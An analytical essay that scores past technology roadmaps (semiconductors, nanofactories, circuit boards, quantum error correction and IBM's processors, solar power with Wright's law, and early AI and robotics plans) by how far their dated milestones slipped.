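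The obstacle was who would pay for the research, which Castellano (2010) estimated would cost $25 billion. Equipment makers had led the previous change, to 300 mm wafers, and one of them, Applied Materials, had paid for a full set of new machines itself from 1996. Doing this again would have been a bad deal for them, because a factory using larger wafers needs fewer machines to make the same number of chips. The first American roadmap had also been wrong about wafer size. According to *Looking to the Future*, that roadmap forecast wafers of up to 400 mm by 2007, but manufacturers were still using 300 mm wafers in 2016.

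### How a schedule can make itself true

Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, using machines and materials from many companies. A new lithography machine is useless without a light-sensitive coating that suits it, masks fine enough for it, and instruments that can measure the result. Each company therefore gains from knowing when the others will be ready, because it will have no buyers if it finishes its part two years early and will lose the sale if it finishes two years late.

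The roadmap gave suppliers dates to work towards. Its lithography group specified that machines, coatings and masks had to be available one year before production, and development versions two or three years before. For the 65 nm node, scheduled for production in 2007, suppliers could see that customers would want trial machines in 2004 or 2005 and finished ones in 2006. Once enough suppliers had invested on that basis, 2007 became a realistic date, partly because the roadmap had set it.

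According to the 2001 roadmap, chipmakers often treated the headline values as targets to reach "ahead of schedule to achieve industry leadership". If every rival knows that a node is due in 2004, a company can get ahead by having it in 2003. The 1994 roadmap had features shrinking by 30 percent every three years, but companies achieved this every two. Starting from 350 nm in 1995, the three-year pace would have led to about 175 nm in 2001, but the industry had reached 130 nm. *A high-level view* (Gargini and Doering, 2002) names the shortening gap between nodes as one of the two main messages of the 2001 edition. The roadmap committee kept moving its dates earlier to catch up with the companies, which gave them a new schedule to beat.

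### Did the roadmap only record a trend?

A sceptic can reply that chips had been improving at about this rate for decades before 1992. The roadmap's numbers were largely an extension of that trend, and its stated challenge was to find out what the industry needed "to stay on Moore's Law". On this view, the density figures would have been about right even if companies had ignored them. In the late 1990s companies moved faster than the roadmap's schedule, which also suggests they weren't simply following it.

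The roadmap's accuracy can't show whether it influenced investment or only recorded what was happening, because density would match the table either way. Occasions when the committee changed a date would provide better evidence. Suppliers should have changed their budgets and delivery plans after the new edition came out if the roadmap influenced investment, but before then if it only recorded what was happening. Their internal plans would show which came first, but companies rarely publish these.

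Another test would compare products the roadmap covered with those it left out. The 2001 edition covered the standard type of silicon chip, which made up over 75 percent of the market, but not chips made from other semiconductors. If the shared schedule mattered, suppliers for standard chips should have been ready at the same time as one another more often than suppliers for the other kinds. A historian could check this, but would have to allow for the far greater funding behind standard chips.

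The same roadmap tables gave the same companies targets for clock speed and wafer size, and the industry missed both. It missed the clock speed targets because there was no affordable way to remove the heat, and the wafer targets because the companies that had to pay expected too little in return. These failures show that the industry didn't hit its other dates just because it had written them down. For density, engineers had a workable route and nearly every company profited from keeping up. There, I think the existing trend and competition probably set the pace, while the roadmap helped suppliers be ready at the same time.

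### A roadmap with no industry behind it

The 2007 *Technology Roadmap for Productive Nanosystems* contrasts with the semiconductor roadmap. It came from a two-year project by the research organisation Battelle and the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology. The goal was atomically precise manufacturing, in which a machine would build products by placing each atom or molecule in a chosen position. The long-term vision was a "nanofactory" that could make many different products this way.

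About a decade later, James Lewis of the Foresight Institute explained why the chip roadmap was a poor model for nanofactories. Chipmakers had to develop the next generation of a successful product, and sales of the current generation paid for the research. There was no current generation of nanofactories to sell, so the money would have to come from industries such as chemistry, biotechnology and materials, which already had other ways to make their products.

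Suppliers who read the 2001 chip roadmap knew roughly when Intel and Samsung would be buying new machines. Publishing the nanosystems roadmap wasn't enough to create that kind of coordination. Suppliers who read it couldn't name a customer, and no funder had committed to the whole programme. Nobody had built a nanofactory by 2026, though more money might not have been enough, since the technical route was also very uncertain.

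### Circuit boards: accurate costs, poor component forecasts

The electronics companies that mount chips on circuit boards had their own roadmaps, from iNEMI, a consortium with about 90 members. *Comparing Past Board Assembly iNEMI Roadmaps to Technology Outcomes* (Balch, 2019), a student project at Dartmouth College, compared the 1994, 2002, 2007, 2013 and 2017 editions. Some industry leaders had complained that the forecasts were inaccurate, but Balch found only some of them inaccurate.

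The best forecasts were for the cost of assembling a board and the time needed to bring a new product into production. For portable devices, the 1994 roadmap forecast that the assembly cost would fall from 2 cents per connection to 0.4 cents in 15 years. Balch found that this forecast was within 0.05 cents of the actual cost.

Forecasts about the components were much too optimistic. The 2007 edition forecast that the spacing between a chip package's connections in portable devices would fall to 0.3 mm by 2011. The 2013 edition moved that date to 2015, and the 2017 edition moved it to 2019, so after ten years the milestone was still two years away. Forecasts about cleaner materials were also too optimistic. The 2007 edition forecast that 90 percent of one type of soldering chemical would be free of certain polluting solvents within about ten years. The 2013 edition put the share at 10 percent.

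These results are uncertain because Balch mostly compared old roadmaps with newer ones and had few measurements of what companies achieved. The 0.05-cent error, for instance, is the gap between a 1994 forecast and a figure in a later roadmap. If iNEMI's members were wrong about their costs in the same way each time, the comparison wouldn't reveal it. The slipping 0.3 mm date is stronger evidence, because if an edition still lists a milestone as a future goal, the industry probably hadn't reached it.

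### The end of the international roadmap

The final edition of the ITRS came out in 2016, when the conditions that had made it useful were disappearing. More than 20 companies made leading-edge chips around 2001, but only four were left: Intel, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries. With so few customers, an equipment maker could ask each one directly what it would need, and the chipmakers had more reason to keep their plans to themselves. Phone makers and cloud companies were also designing their own chips, with different priorities.

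The numbers in process names had become less meaningful too. Manufacturers named their processes "14 nm" or "10 nm" although no half-pitch on the chip was that small. The roadmap had cut the expected growth in clock speed to about 4 percent a year, from an average of 26 percent in the 2001 table. The final edition predicted that transistors would stop shrinking around 2021 and that manufacturers would stack them in layers instead.

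The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, took over the roadmap in 2016 and renamed it the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems. The new version starts from the needs of whole systems, such as phones and data centres, as well as the size of transistors. Its tables still list required values by year, but they now include only the years in which the authors expect a new generation of chips (IEEE, 2021). The lithography team polls its members on the main options and their timing.

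IEEE's *More Moore* (2016) forecast much slower gains in speed than the 2001 edition of the industry's roadmap. It projected that performance would improve by 22 percent from one node to the next, over seven nodes between 2015 and 2030, for a total of about 3.3 times in 15 years. The 2001 edition had projected that clock speed alone would rise fourfold in six years.

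## Quantum computing: the US goals for 2007 and 2012

The chip roadmap could extend a trend that had held for decades. Physicists wrote the American roadmap for quantum computing in 2002 without such a trend, because most laboratories were still trying to control a single quantum bit. They had to set dates for scientific results that nobody had achieved. In 2020 IBM began publishing dates for its own quantum processors, and it met most of the early ones. The field therefore allows a comparison between dates for scientific results and dates for a company's own products.

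### Qubits and error correction

A quantum bit, or qubit, is a physical system with two states that can stand for 0 and 1, such as two energy levels of an atom or of a small superconducting circuit. Unlike an ordinary bit, a qubit can be in a combination of both states until someone measures it. Algorithms that use these combinations should solve a few kinds of problem far faster than any known method on an ordinary computer, such as factoring the large numbers that protect encrypted messages.

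Stray fields and imperfect control easily disturb qubits. On the most powerful machine IBM offered in early 2026, about one in 465 two-qubit operations went wrong, according to ZDNet Korea's *IBM, 120큐빗 양자칩 ‘나이트호크’ 공개…연산 30% 더 강해졌다*. Factoring a large number would take many millions of operations.

Physicists deal with this by spreading the information in one "logical" qubit over several physical ones. They use extra qubits to check whether groups of physical qubits agree, which shows where an error happened without revealing the stored value. Reading the physical qubits directly would destroy the combination. New errors keep occurring, so the machine has to repeat the check. It has to catch both bit flips, which swap 0 and 1, and phase flips, which change the relation between the two halves of the combination.

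A concatenated code is a code inside a code. Engineers build logical qubits from physical ones, then use those logical qubits as the parts of a better one. Suppose each operation fails with probability p, and the code helps only if p is below a threshold t. In a simple model, the error rate after k levels is:

error rate = t × (p ÷ t)^(2^k)

If the threshold t is 1 percent and the error rate per operation p is 0.1 percent, one level of encoding cuts the error rate to 0.01 percent and two levels cut it to 0.0001 percent. But if p is 2 percent, two levels raise the error rate to 16 percent. Even a laboratory with plenty of qubits gains nothing from the code until its error rate per operation is below t.

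### What the panel wanted

ARDA's *A Quantum Information Science and Technology Roadmap* (2004) revises a document from December 2002. ARDA was a research agency for the US intelligence services. Its panel of 18 researchers met in January 2002 and chose one goal for 2007 and another for 2012.

The goal for 2007 was to encode a qubit in several physical qubits, correct its errors repeatedly, and transfer its state accurately to another set of physical qubits. The panel thought this would take about ten physical qubits.

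The goal for 2012 was to "implement a concatenated quantum error-correcting code". The panel expected this to take about 50 physical qubits, close to the limit of what an ordinary computer can simulate. Two levels of a common seven-qubit code use 49 qubits, not counting the extra ones needed to check for errors. In the accompanying text, the panel also wanted researchers to perform all the operations of a fault-tolerant computer (one that keeps errors under control as it runs) on several logical qubits, and to run a simple algorithm on them.

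The panel called its objective for 2012 "a desired outcome, not a prediction", so the goals were targets. But it also wrote that small-scale fault-tolerant computing within a decade was "realistic to predict", and that the goals were attainable if the field kept its momentum. In 2004 it considered whether to make the timeline more aggressive and left it unchanged. Readers could reasonably have planned around these dates, although the panel warned that breakthroughs in basic science don't follow a schedule.

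### Which experiments count

The answer depends heavily on how strictly one reads the goals. The table measures each slip ratio from 2002.

| Goal and reading | First experiment | Qubits and errors | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007: repeated correction of one kind of error | Innsbruck, 2011 | 3 ions, up to 3 rounds | 1.8 |
| 2007: repeated correction of both kinds | Honeywell, 2021 | 10 ions; 0.17% error in preparing and reading the logical qubit, 0.24% for a physical one | 3.8 |
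| 2007: all three parts, including the transfer | Quantinuum, 2024 | Up to 30 ions; transfer 97.5% accurate | 4.4 |
| 2012: any concatenated code | MIT and Dartmouth, 2005 | 4 atomic nuclei, phase errors only | 0.3 |
| 2012: about 50 qubits, near the limit of simulation | Google, 2019 | 53 superconducting qubits; about 0.6% error per two-qubit operation | 1.7 |
| 2012: a concatenated code with several logical qubits | Quantinuum, 2025 | 98 ions, 48 logical qubits; about 0.08% error per two-qubit operation | 2.3 |

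Counting the 2011 experiment as meeting the 2007 goal is the most generous reading. The Innsbruck team corrected errors repeatedly, but its code didn't correct bit flips, so it couldn't have protected a real computation. The 2021 experiment fits the goal better and used the ten qubits the panel had estimated. Honeywell's quantum business became part of Quantinuum, which later achieved the accurate transfer between logical qubits.

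The panel also listed "extending the lifetime of quantum information" as part of the 2007 goal. A Yale team narrowly achieved this in 2016, but with a single microwave cavity instead of several qubits. In 2024 Google encoded a logical qubit in 101 physical ones, with an error rate of 0.143 percent per round of correction. The logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip. A strict scorer would therefore say the goal was met in 2024, which gives a ratio of actual to predicted time of 4.4, whether or not the transfer is required.

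By 2005, Innsbruck physicists had enough qubits for the 2007 goal. They had entangled eight ions, linking them in one shared quantum state. But they still needed more precise operations and a way to measure and reset some ions in the middle of a run without disturbing the rest, and this held up the goal.

The 2012 goal has an even wider spread, because its headline gives no minimum size for the code. The 2005 team, which included the panel member David Cory, met the literal wording seven years early with four carbon nuclei in a molecule. That was not a test bed for quantum computing, which was the panel's purpose. Quantinuum's experiment is much closer to that purpose, but its results relied partly on discarding runs in which the checks found errors. A critic could require a full algorithm that corrects every error as it runs, and by that standard the goal was still unmet in 2026, with a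 ratio above 2.4.

Part of the delay came from a change of method. Most groups with superconducting chips switched from concatenation to the surface code, which arranges qubits in a grid, needs links only between neighbours and tolerates higher error rates. Google's 2024 result used the surface code and showed that a larger code made fewer errors, which was the panel's purpose in choosing concatenation. If the 2012 goal is scored by that purpose, its ratio is 2.2.

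Every reading of the goals that involves working error correction at a useful scale has a ratio above 2. The National Academies' *Quantum Computing* (2019), published seven years after the 2012 deadline, still said that a scalable, fully error-corrected machine "appears to be far off".

### Hardware: no winner chosen

The panel rated each type of hardware on its promise and its progress so far. Trapped ions did best on the basic requirements for a quantum computer. Nuclear magnetic resonance, which uses the nuclei in a molecule as qubits, was well ahead in experiments, but the panel doubted that its liquid form could be scaled up. Superconducting circuits were less proven, though the 2004 edition noted how long their qubits had begun to last.

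These judgements have held up well. Trapped ions account for most of the firsts in the table, and nuclear magnetic resonance ceased to be a contender. Superconducting circuits advanced further than the ratings implied, and neutral atoms, also on the panel's list, became a serious competitor after 2020.

The panel's best decision was not to choose among the competing technologies. Its members all agreed that it was too early, and that the eventual technology might not have been invented yet. A funder who had backed only the most advanced experiments of 2002 would have put everything into nuclear magnetic resonance. Yale physicists didn't propose the transmon, the type of superconducting qubit that IBM and Google later adopted, until 2007.

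### IBM's processors

IBM published a roadmap in September 2020 with a processor size for each of the next three years. The table also includes some of IBM's later milestones.

| Milestone | Set | Due | Result by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle, 127 qubits | 2020 | 2021 | Met |
| Osprey, 433 qubits | 2020 | 2022 | Met |
| Condor, 1,121 qubits | 2020 | 2023 | Met |
| Kookaburra, at least 4,158 linked qubits | 2022 | 2025 | Not built in that form |
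| Loon, a test chip for error correction | 2025 | 2025 | Met |
| Nighthawk, 120 qubits, delivered to users | 2025 | 2025 | Early access around the end of the year |
| 7,500 operations on Nighthawk | 2025 | 2026 | Met on 120 qubits |
| Kookaburra, a logical processor with memory | 2025 | 2026 | Not yet due |
| Starling, 200 logical qubits | 2025 | 2029 | Not yet due |

IBM met five or six of the seven milestones with a result, depending on whether limited early access counts as delivering Nighthawk. The Quantum Insider's *IBM Reveals New Quantum Processors, Software and Algorithm Advances* (2025) gave the end of 2025 as Nighthawk's expected delivery date. ZDNet Korea noted that the first machine arrived with restrictions. It needed 4 milliseconds between runs instead of 0.25, and couldn't yet adjust a program in response to measurements made partway through. Tom's Hardware reported that IBM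 also finished a fast error decoder, which identifies the errors that have occurred, a year ahead of schedule.

Meeting the targets for processor size is little evidence of usefulness. Condor performed about as well as the much smaller Osprey, and IBM built its later systems around Heron, a 133-qubit chip with lower error rates that it announced on the same day as Condor. IBM's *Hardware for useful quantum computing* lists versions of Heron and Nighthawk as its current processors, but not Condor.

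IBM also changed what it measured. Its 2020 roadmap set targets in qubits. In the same period the company promoted "quantum volume", a combined score for the size and accuracy of the circuits a machine could run, and promised to double it every year. From 2023 its main measure was the number of operations a circuit could contain. Starling's targets are the number of logical qubits and the number of operations run on them.

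These changes made sense because a thousand unreliable qubits are of little use. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *IBM outlines quantum computing roadmap through 2029, fault-tolerant systems*, thought vendors had realised they couldn't make enough qubits for real uses and had turned to error correction instead. But the changes also make a missed target harder to see. In its 2022 roadmap, IBM planned Kookaburra as a system of more than 4,000 qubits in 2025. IBM (2025) used the name for a different device, due in 2026.

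Qubit counts have also become harder to follow. Hardwareluxx's *IBM Quantum Nighthawk r3* reports that IBM's next chip has 2,034 physical qubits, of which users can program 520. IBM (2026) plans to link two of these chips in 2027, giving 1,040 programmable qubits. That is fewer qubits than Condor had in 2023, although the new system should run much longer computations.

If one operation in 1,000 goes wrong, only about one run in 1,800 gets through 7,500 operations without an error. IBM's claim to run such circuits accurately therefore depends on software that combines many noisy runs to estimate the noise-free answer. The roadmap had allowed for "up to" three linked Nighthawk chips in 2026, and the reported result used one.

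Other companies' records are mixed. In 2020, IonQ, which uses trapped ions, set a target of 64 "algorithmic qubits", its own measure, by 2025. It announced in September 2025 that it had reached the target, but by then it had published a new roadmap with goals for physical and logical qubits. Rigetti, which makes superconducting chips, told investors in 2021 to expect 1,000 qubits in 2024, but its largest system in 2024 had 84.

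### Dating a product and dating a discovery

When IBM set a date for Eagle, it already had a 65-qubit chip of a similar kind and a factory line to make the next one. It controlled the budget and could see which parts were behind schedule before it published a date. The ARDA panel set dates for results that required error rates no laboratory had reached, and it had no say over how most of the laboratories spent their time.

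A company can also meet a date by delivering a worse product. Condor counted as a 1,121-qubit chip no matter how noisy its qubits were, and Nighthawk could go to customers before all its functions worked. Physicists can't meet an error-correction goal this way, because a code adds more errors than it removes when the qubits' error rates are above the threshold.

The comparison is a little unfair to the panel, since IBM's 2020 dates were only one to three years away and the panel's were five and ten. IBM also wrote its own definitions of success. Rigetti's miss shows that a company can promise a product before it knows how to build it. IBM came closest to this with the first version of Kookaburra, which needed chip-to-chip links that were still experimental. As late as 2026, IBM's links between Nighthawk chips transferred a qubit's state with 99.3 percent accuracy, against a target of 99.9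 percent.

### What IBM promises for 2029

IBM's Starling is due in 2029 and is meant to run 100 million operations on 200 logical qubits. It depends on results nobody has yet demonstrated, although IBM presents it as the next machine in a product line. To have a reasonable chance of finishing such a run, it can make only about one error per 100 million operations. Google's best logical qubit in 2024 had about one error per 700 rounds of correction.

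Recent progress has been quick. In July 2026, researchers at IBM and the University of Chicago reported an experiment with 70 logical qubits and 2,415 two-qubit operations, with effective error rates ten times lower than those of the physical qubits (IBM, 2026). Starling would need roughly 40,000 times as many operations. The experiment took about 15 minutes, and IBM claims that leading methods on ordinary computers would take infeasibly long. *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'* (Greene, 2026) reports this claim and two others like it, which IBM has invited others to disprove. IBM counts its 2026 milestone for "quantum advantage" as delivered, but that may be premature. Google made a similar claim for its 53-qubit chip in 2019, and other researchers later did the same calculation on ordinary computers.

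Kookaburra is the next test of the 2029 date, because it should show a logical processor and a quantum memory working in one module. Xataka's *IBM prepara Kookaburra, el procesador cuántico* expected IBM to unveil it at a conference starting on 11 November 2026. IBM's announcement about Nighthawk that day doesn't mention Kookaburra. IBM plans to link two such modules in 2027 with a system called Cockatoo, and will have less time to do so if Kookaburra is delayed until that year.

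In October IBM (2026) announced that it had reached the third stage of a DARPA programme in which independent experts test whether a company can build a fault-tolerant quantum computer. The experts' findings should be better evidence about Starling than IBM's record on processor sizes, because they concern the part of IBM's plan that still depends on new science.

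## Solar power: roadmaps that expected too little

Most dated goals for hydrogen cars, synthetic cells and quantum computers were missed, but the world installed solar panels far sooner than three prominent roadmaps projected. A solar panel, or photovoltaic module, turns sunlight directly into electricity. Its capacity is its output in full sun, so a 400-watt panel produces less than that for most of the day and nothing at night. The world had about 0.8 gigawatts (GW, or billion watts) of solar capacity in 2000 and nearly 3,000 GW by the end of 2025.

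### Three roadmaps

American solar companies published a roadmap in 2001. They expected 15 GW of capacity in the United States and 70 GW worldwide by 2020 (U.S. Photovoltaic Industry Roadmap Steering Committee, *Solar-Electric Power*, 2003 reprint). They wanted complete systems to cost buyers $3 to $4 per watt in 2010, and the cost of making a panel to fall to a fifth by 2010 and a tenth by 2020. They assumed sales would grow by 25 percent a year, and they asked for tax credits and at least $100 million a year in federal research money.

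NEDO, a government agency that funds energy research, produced Japan's roadmap, PV2030, in 2004. Kurokawa, the engineer who proposed it, took its cost targets from the prices that solar electricity would have to match (Kurokawa, 2007): 23 yen per kilowatt-hour by 2010 (the household price), 14 yen by 2020 (the industrial price) and 7 yen by 2030 (the wholesale price). The US Energy Department had set its hydrogen goals the same way. NEDO also wanted Japan to have 100 GW of panels by 2030, enough for about a tenth of its electricity.

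The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises 28 industrialised countries, published the third roadmap in 2010 as part of a plan to halve the world's carbon emissions. The *Technology Roadmap* called its milestone dates "indicative of relative urgency". It projected 200 GW of solar capacity worldwide by 2020, 900 GW by 2030, 2,000 GW by 2040 and 3,000 GW by 2050. A large solar plant cost about $4,000 per kilowatt in 2008, and the IEA (2010) gave milestones of $1,800 for 2020, $1,200 for 2030 and $800 for 2050.

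### Capacity came early

| Capacity | Set | Due | First passed | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 GW in the United States | 2001 | 2020 | 2014 | 0.7 |
| 70 GW worldwide | 2001 | 2020 | 2011 | 0.5 |
| 100 GW in Japan | 2004 | 2030 | 2025 | 0.8 |
| 200 GW worldwide | 2010 | 2020 | 2015 | 0.5 |
| 900 GW worldwide | 2010 | 2030 | 2021 | 0.6 |
| 2,000 GW worldwide | 2010 | 2040 | 2024 | 0.5 |
| 3,000 GW worldwide | 2010 | 2050 | Early 2026 | 0.4 |

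The world dates up to 2024 come from the yearly totals in IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026). World capacity was 2,974 GW at the end of 2025, and de l'Epine (2026), the report's lead author, said in spring 2026 that it had already passed 3,000 GW. In 2020 it was 780 GW, 11 times what the American companies had expected and nearly four times the IEA's figure.

Japan's result is the least certain. IEA PVPS counts the output of the panels, which at most large plants is 10 to 50 percent more than the plant can feed into the grid. If NEDO meant output to the grid, Japan was probably still short of 100 GW in 2025.

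Advocates of solar power also underestimated its growth. *Solar Generation* (2001), by Greenpeace and the European solar trade association EPIA, included a scenario of 207 GW worldwide by 2020. Neither group had an obvious reason to be cautious. In 2010, the IEA gave almost the same figure for 2020.

The IEA's revised forecast was closer but still much too low, even though it looked only six years ahead. *Technology Roadmap, Solar Photovoltaic Energy* (Philibert, 2014), the second edition, reported that the world would probably reach the original 2020 figure five years early, and raised the expected capacity for 2020 to a little over twice that figure.

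Japan's government underestimated solar power more than its own researchers did. According to pv magazine's *Horizon sun*, its 2010 energy plan set a target of 53 GW for 2030, and it later expected 64 GW, both well below the 100 GW that NEDO had chosen in 2004. Japan already had 71.7 GW, measured at the panels, by the end of 2020, according to TaiyangNews' *Japan Eyes Over 108 GW Solar Power Capacity By 2030*.

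At least one forecast, however, was too optimistic. The IEA's 2010 roadmap mentions a European plan that projected 400 GW in Europe alone by 2020. Europe reached that level only in 2025, so a planner who distrusted the IEA's caution and used this figure instead would have expected too much.

The American and Japanese roadmaps also overestimated how well their own countries' manufacturers would do. The American companies hoped to ship 7.2 GW of panels in 2020, out of an expected world market of 17 GW. The world installed 146 GW that year, but American factories still made less than 7.2 GW. Japan accounted for about 45 percent of world production in 2003, according to NEDO. When the agency revised its roadmap in 2009, it assumed that Japan could supply about a third of the panels needed abroad. Chinese companies took most of that market instead.

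### Cost targets missed, then overtaken

The table shows that solar power was behind schedule on cost in 2010, even though capacity was growing faster than planned.

| Cost target | Due | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system at $3–4 per watt in the US | 2010 | About $6 for a home; near $4 only for the largest plants | Mostly missed |
| 23 yen per kilowatt-hour in Japan | 2010 | More than 27 yen at a large plant | Missed |
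| 14 yen per kilowatt-hour in Japan | 2020 | 13.1 yen at efficient plants, 15.3 yen on average | Met by the best plants |
| Large plants at $1,800 per kilowatt | 2020 | Reached in the most advanced markets by 2014 | Met early |
| 7 yen per kilowatt-hour in Japan | 2030 | Forecast of 5–6 yen | Not yet due |
| Large plants at $1,200 per kilowatt | 2030 | World average below this by about 2019 | Met early |

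American households didn't typically pay less than $4 per watt until about 2017, or a few years earlier after adjusting for inflation. Counting to 2017, the price took 16 years to fall that far instead of nine, a slip ratio of 1.8. The U.S. Department of Energy had set its own later goal of $3.30 per watt by 2015. The roadmap's targets for the cost of making panels are harder to score because few manufacturers published their costs.

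The 27 yen in the table is a rough calculation. Japan for Sustainability reports that a large Japanese plant cost 450,000 yen per kilowatt in 2010. If the owner repays that over 20 years at 3 percent interest, the payments are about 30,000 yen a year. A kilowatt of panels in Japan produces about 1,100 kilowatt-hours a year, so each kilowatt-hour costs about 27 yen before maintenance. This is still well below the 45 yen that NS Energy gave as the cost when NEDO was aiming for 23. The Renewable Energy Institute estimated the figures for efficient and average plants and made the 2030 forecast.

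A shortage of purified silicon was one reason for the missed targets. The American companies had warned in 2001 that their plans required silicon at less than $20 a kilogram. Demand then grew faster than refineries could expand, and by 2008 some buyers were paying more than $400. The shortage ended when new refineries opened and Spain cut its solar subsidies. System prices fell by 40 percent between 2008 and 2009, according to the IEA. A speaker in the National Academies' *The Future of Photovoltaics Manufacturing in the United States* (2011) complained that sceptics still considered a dollar per watt a distant goal for panel costs when manufacturers had already achieved it.

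### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time a factory doubled the total number it had built. Wright's law applies the same pattern to the unit cost of other products:

C(x) = C(1) · x^(−b)

Here x is cumulative production, meaning every unit made so far. C(1) is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how steeply the cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the percentage saved with each doubling, called the learning rate, is:

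learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

If the learning rate is 18 percent, then 2^(−b) is 0.82 and b is about 0.286. To halve the cost, manufacturers have to multiply cumulative production by 2^(1/b), or about 11. This takes about 9 years if cumulative production grows by 30 percent a year, and about 25 years if it grows by 10 percent. A forecaster who knew the learning rate exactly could still get the date wrong by 16 years by assuming the wrong growth rate.

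This is roughly what happened to the IEA. The next table starts from the actual cost in 2008 and applies an 18 percent learning rate, using the world's installed capacity as a stand-in for cumulative production.

| World capacity | IEA's cost milestone per kW | Cost from Wright's law |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5 GW (2008) | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| 200 GW | $1,800 | $1,890 |
| 900 GW | $1,200 | $1,230 |
| 3,000 GW | $800 | $870 |

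The IEA's costs are within about 10 percent of those the law predicts at every step. They were reasonable for the number of panels installed, but the IEA's dates were much too late. The world reached 200 GW in 2015 instead of 2020, and large plants in the most advanced markets reached the matching cost at about the same time.

Sales of fuel cell cars never took off. With flat sales and the same learning rate, a cost reached after five years of production would not halve until about year 56. Setting a sensible date for a cost target for such a product requires first estimating how many people will buy it.

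### Why production grew so fast

The IEA's figure for 2020 was too low partly because the market grew quickly while its staff were writing. Their latest full data were for 2008, when the world installed almost 6 GW, but by 2010 it was installing 17 GW a year. They also assumed that the market would grow 17 percent a year, although growth had averaged 40 percent for more than a decade. The outdated starting point explains about half of the error. If the market had grown 17 percent a year from its true 2010 level, the world would have had about 490 GW in 2020. The market actually grew about 24 percent a year, and the total reached 780 GW.

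Small differences in annual growth have large effects over two decades. Solar sales grew by an average of about 39 percent a year instead of 25, so the world installed 146 GW in 2020 instead of the 17 GW the American companies had expected.

Subsidies created much of this demand. Japan helped households buy solar systems from 1994 to 2005. Germany then became the largest market by guaranteeing owners a high price for their solar electricity for 20 years (a feed-in tariff). Spain and other countries followed, and Japan introduced its own tariff in 2012. These governments paid for the early doublings of production in Wright's law, when panels were too expensive for most buyers.

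Chinese manufacturers made it possible to meet that demand. They increased their output of solar cells from less than 0.1 GW in 2005 to 2 GW in 2008 and exported more than 95 percent of it. The IEA knew about this growth but didn't foresee how many panels China would install at home. China's official target for 2020 was 1.8 GW, and the experts it cited thought 20 GW was possible. China had about 250 GW by then and 1,464 GW by the end of 2025.

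China's own installations explain only part of the IEA's error, though. The rest of the world still passed 900 GW in 2023, seven years early. Many of the panels installed there came from Chinese factories, so this comparison doesn't show what would have happened without Chinese manufacturing.

Prices also fell because factories can now make far more panels than the world buys, which has little to do with learning. IEA PVPS reports that panel prices in China fell by more than 60 percent from early 2023, while manufacturers lost almost $5 billion from early 2024. Wright's law with an 18 percent learning rate would predict a fall of about 23 percent for the growth in capacity between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. Investment also reflects the glut. *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (2026), from the European Commission's research centre, found that investment in solar power fell by 11.5 percent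 in 2025 while new capacity rose by more than 15 percent. Planners shouldn't extrapolate from these prices, because manufacturers can't sell below cost indefinitely.

Solar power may reach future cost levels later than forecast if growth slows. Annual installations grew by 93 percent in 2023 but only 16 percent in 2025. TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installs Hit 664 GW In 2025; 8% Drop Ahead* reports that a trade association's central forecast is for installations to fall in 2026. Cumulative capacity last grew 11-fold in about nine years. If the world kept installing the same amount each year as in 2025, another 11-fold increase would take more than 40 years.

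### Is production the cause?

Wright's law describes a correlation, and critics object that production may not cause the fall in cost. Research spending and factory size grew along with solar production and could also explain the lower costs. Causation also runs the other way, since cheaper panels attract more buyers. The IEA (2014) wrote that deployment and falling costs "have each been driving the other". The effect of production is hard to separate from the effect of time because cumulative production of a successful product often grows at a fairly steady rate. When it does, a cost that falls by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of production, follows the same curve as Wright's law.

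Evidence from solar panels supports part of the objection. Gregory Nemet, an energy policy researcher, broke down the fall in panel costs from the 1970s to 2001 and found that most of it came from larger factories, more efficient panels and cheaper silicon. Experience of making panels explained little of the change in these factors. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik later studied the period from 1980 to 2012 and ranked public and private research as the most important cause. After 2001, factory size became almost as important.

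These findings weaken the idea that workers simply learn by repetition, but they leave a large role for sales. Companies build bigger factories and pay for more research when they expect to sell more panels. Kurokawa thought cost depended mainly on manufacturing technology and market size, and wanted Japan to improve the technology and expand the market together.

The best test of whether production lowers costs is a case where production rose for reasons unrelated to price. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used American military production in the Second World War, when the government ordered what it needed at almost any cost. They attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to growing experience and half to a trend that would have continued anyway. The split may be different for solar panels, but if it is similar, governments that subsidised sales brought forward the dates when solar reached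 given costs by less than the simple formula implies.

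## Artificial intelligence: dated plans and how they have fared

In 2015 artificial intelligence had no roadmap like the chip industry's. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, knew of no detailed, explicit roadmap for the field. The closest thing was a group of robotics roadmaps with milestones for 5, 10 and 15 years ahead. They rarely included reasons for their dates, which Brundage thought often seemed to be based on intuition. Most of the milestones were also described only in words, without numbers to check.

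Individual scientists had been making dated predictions about AI since the 1950s, and Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of these to the original texts. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, so the slip ratio was 4.0. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, making a more extreme prediction, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. This one probably shouldn't count, because Minsky denied saying it and the article has so many other errors that his denial is believable.

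In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. When the project wound down in 1992, its engineers had built some advanced parallel computers, but nothing that most people would have called intelligent.

### Robots that drive and grasp

Henrik Christensen, a roboticist then at Georgia Tech, led the first American robotics roadmap. The Computing Research Association's *A Roadmap for US Robotics* (2009) lists Sebastian Thrun, who started Google's self-driving car project that year, among the leaders, so the group knew a lot about driverless cars. The association reports that Christensen presented the findings to a new congressional caucus on robotics in May 2009.

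The roadmap was partly an argument for more funding. According to the summary in Kellett's *Roadmap to the Future* (2009), it warned that the United States was investing far too little in robotics research and would lose its lead in medical and service robots. In the second edition, *A Roadmap for U.S. Robotics* (2013), Christensen's group credited the roadmap with bringing about the National Robotics Initiative, which the government launched in 2011.

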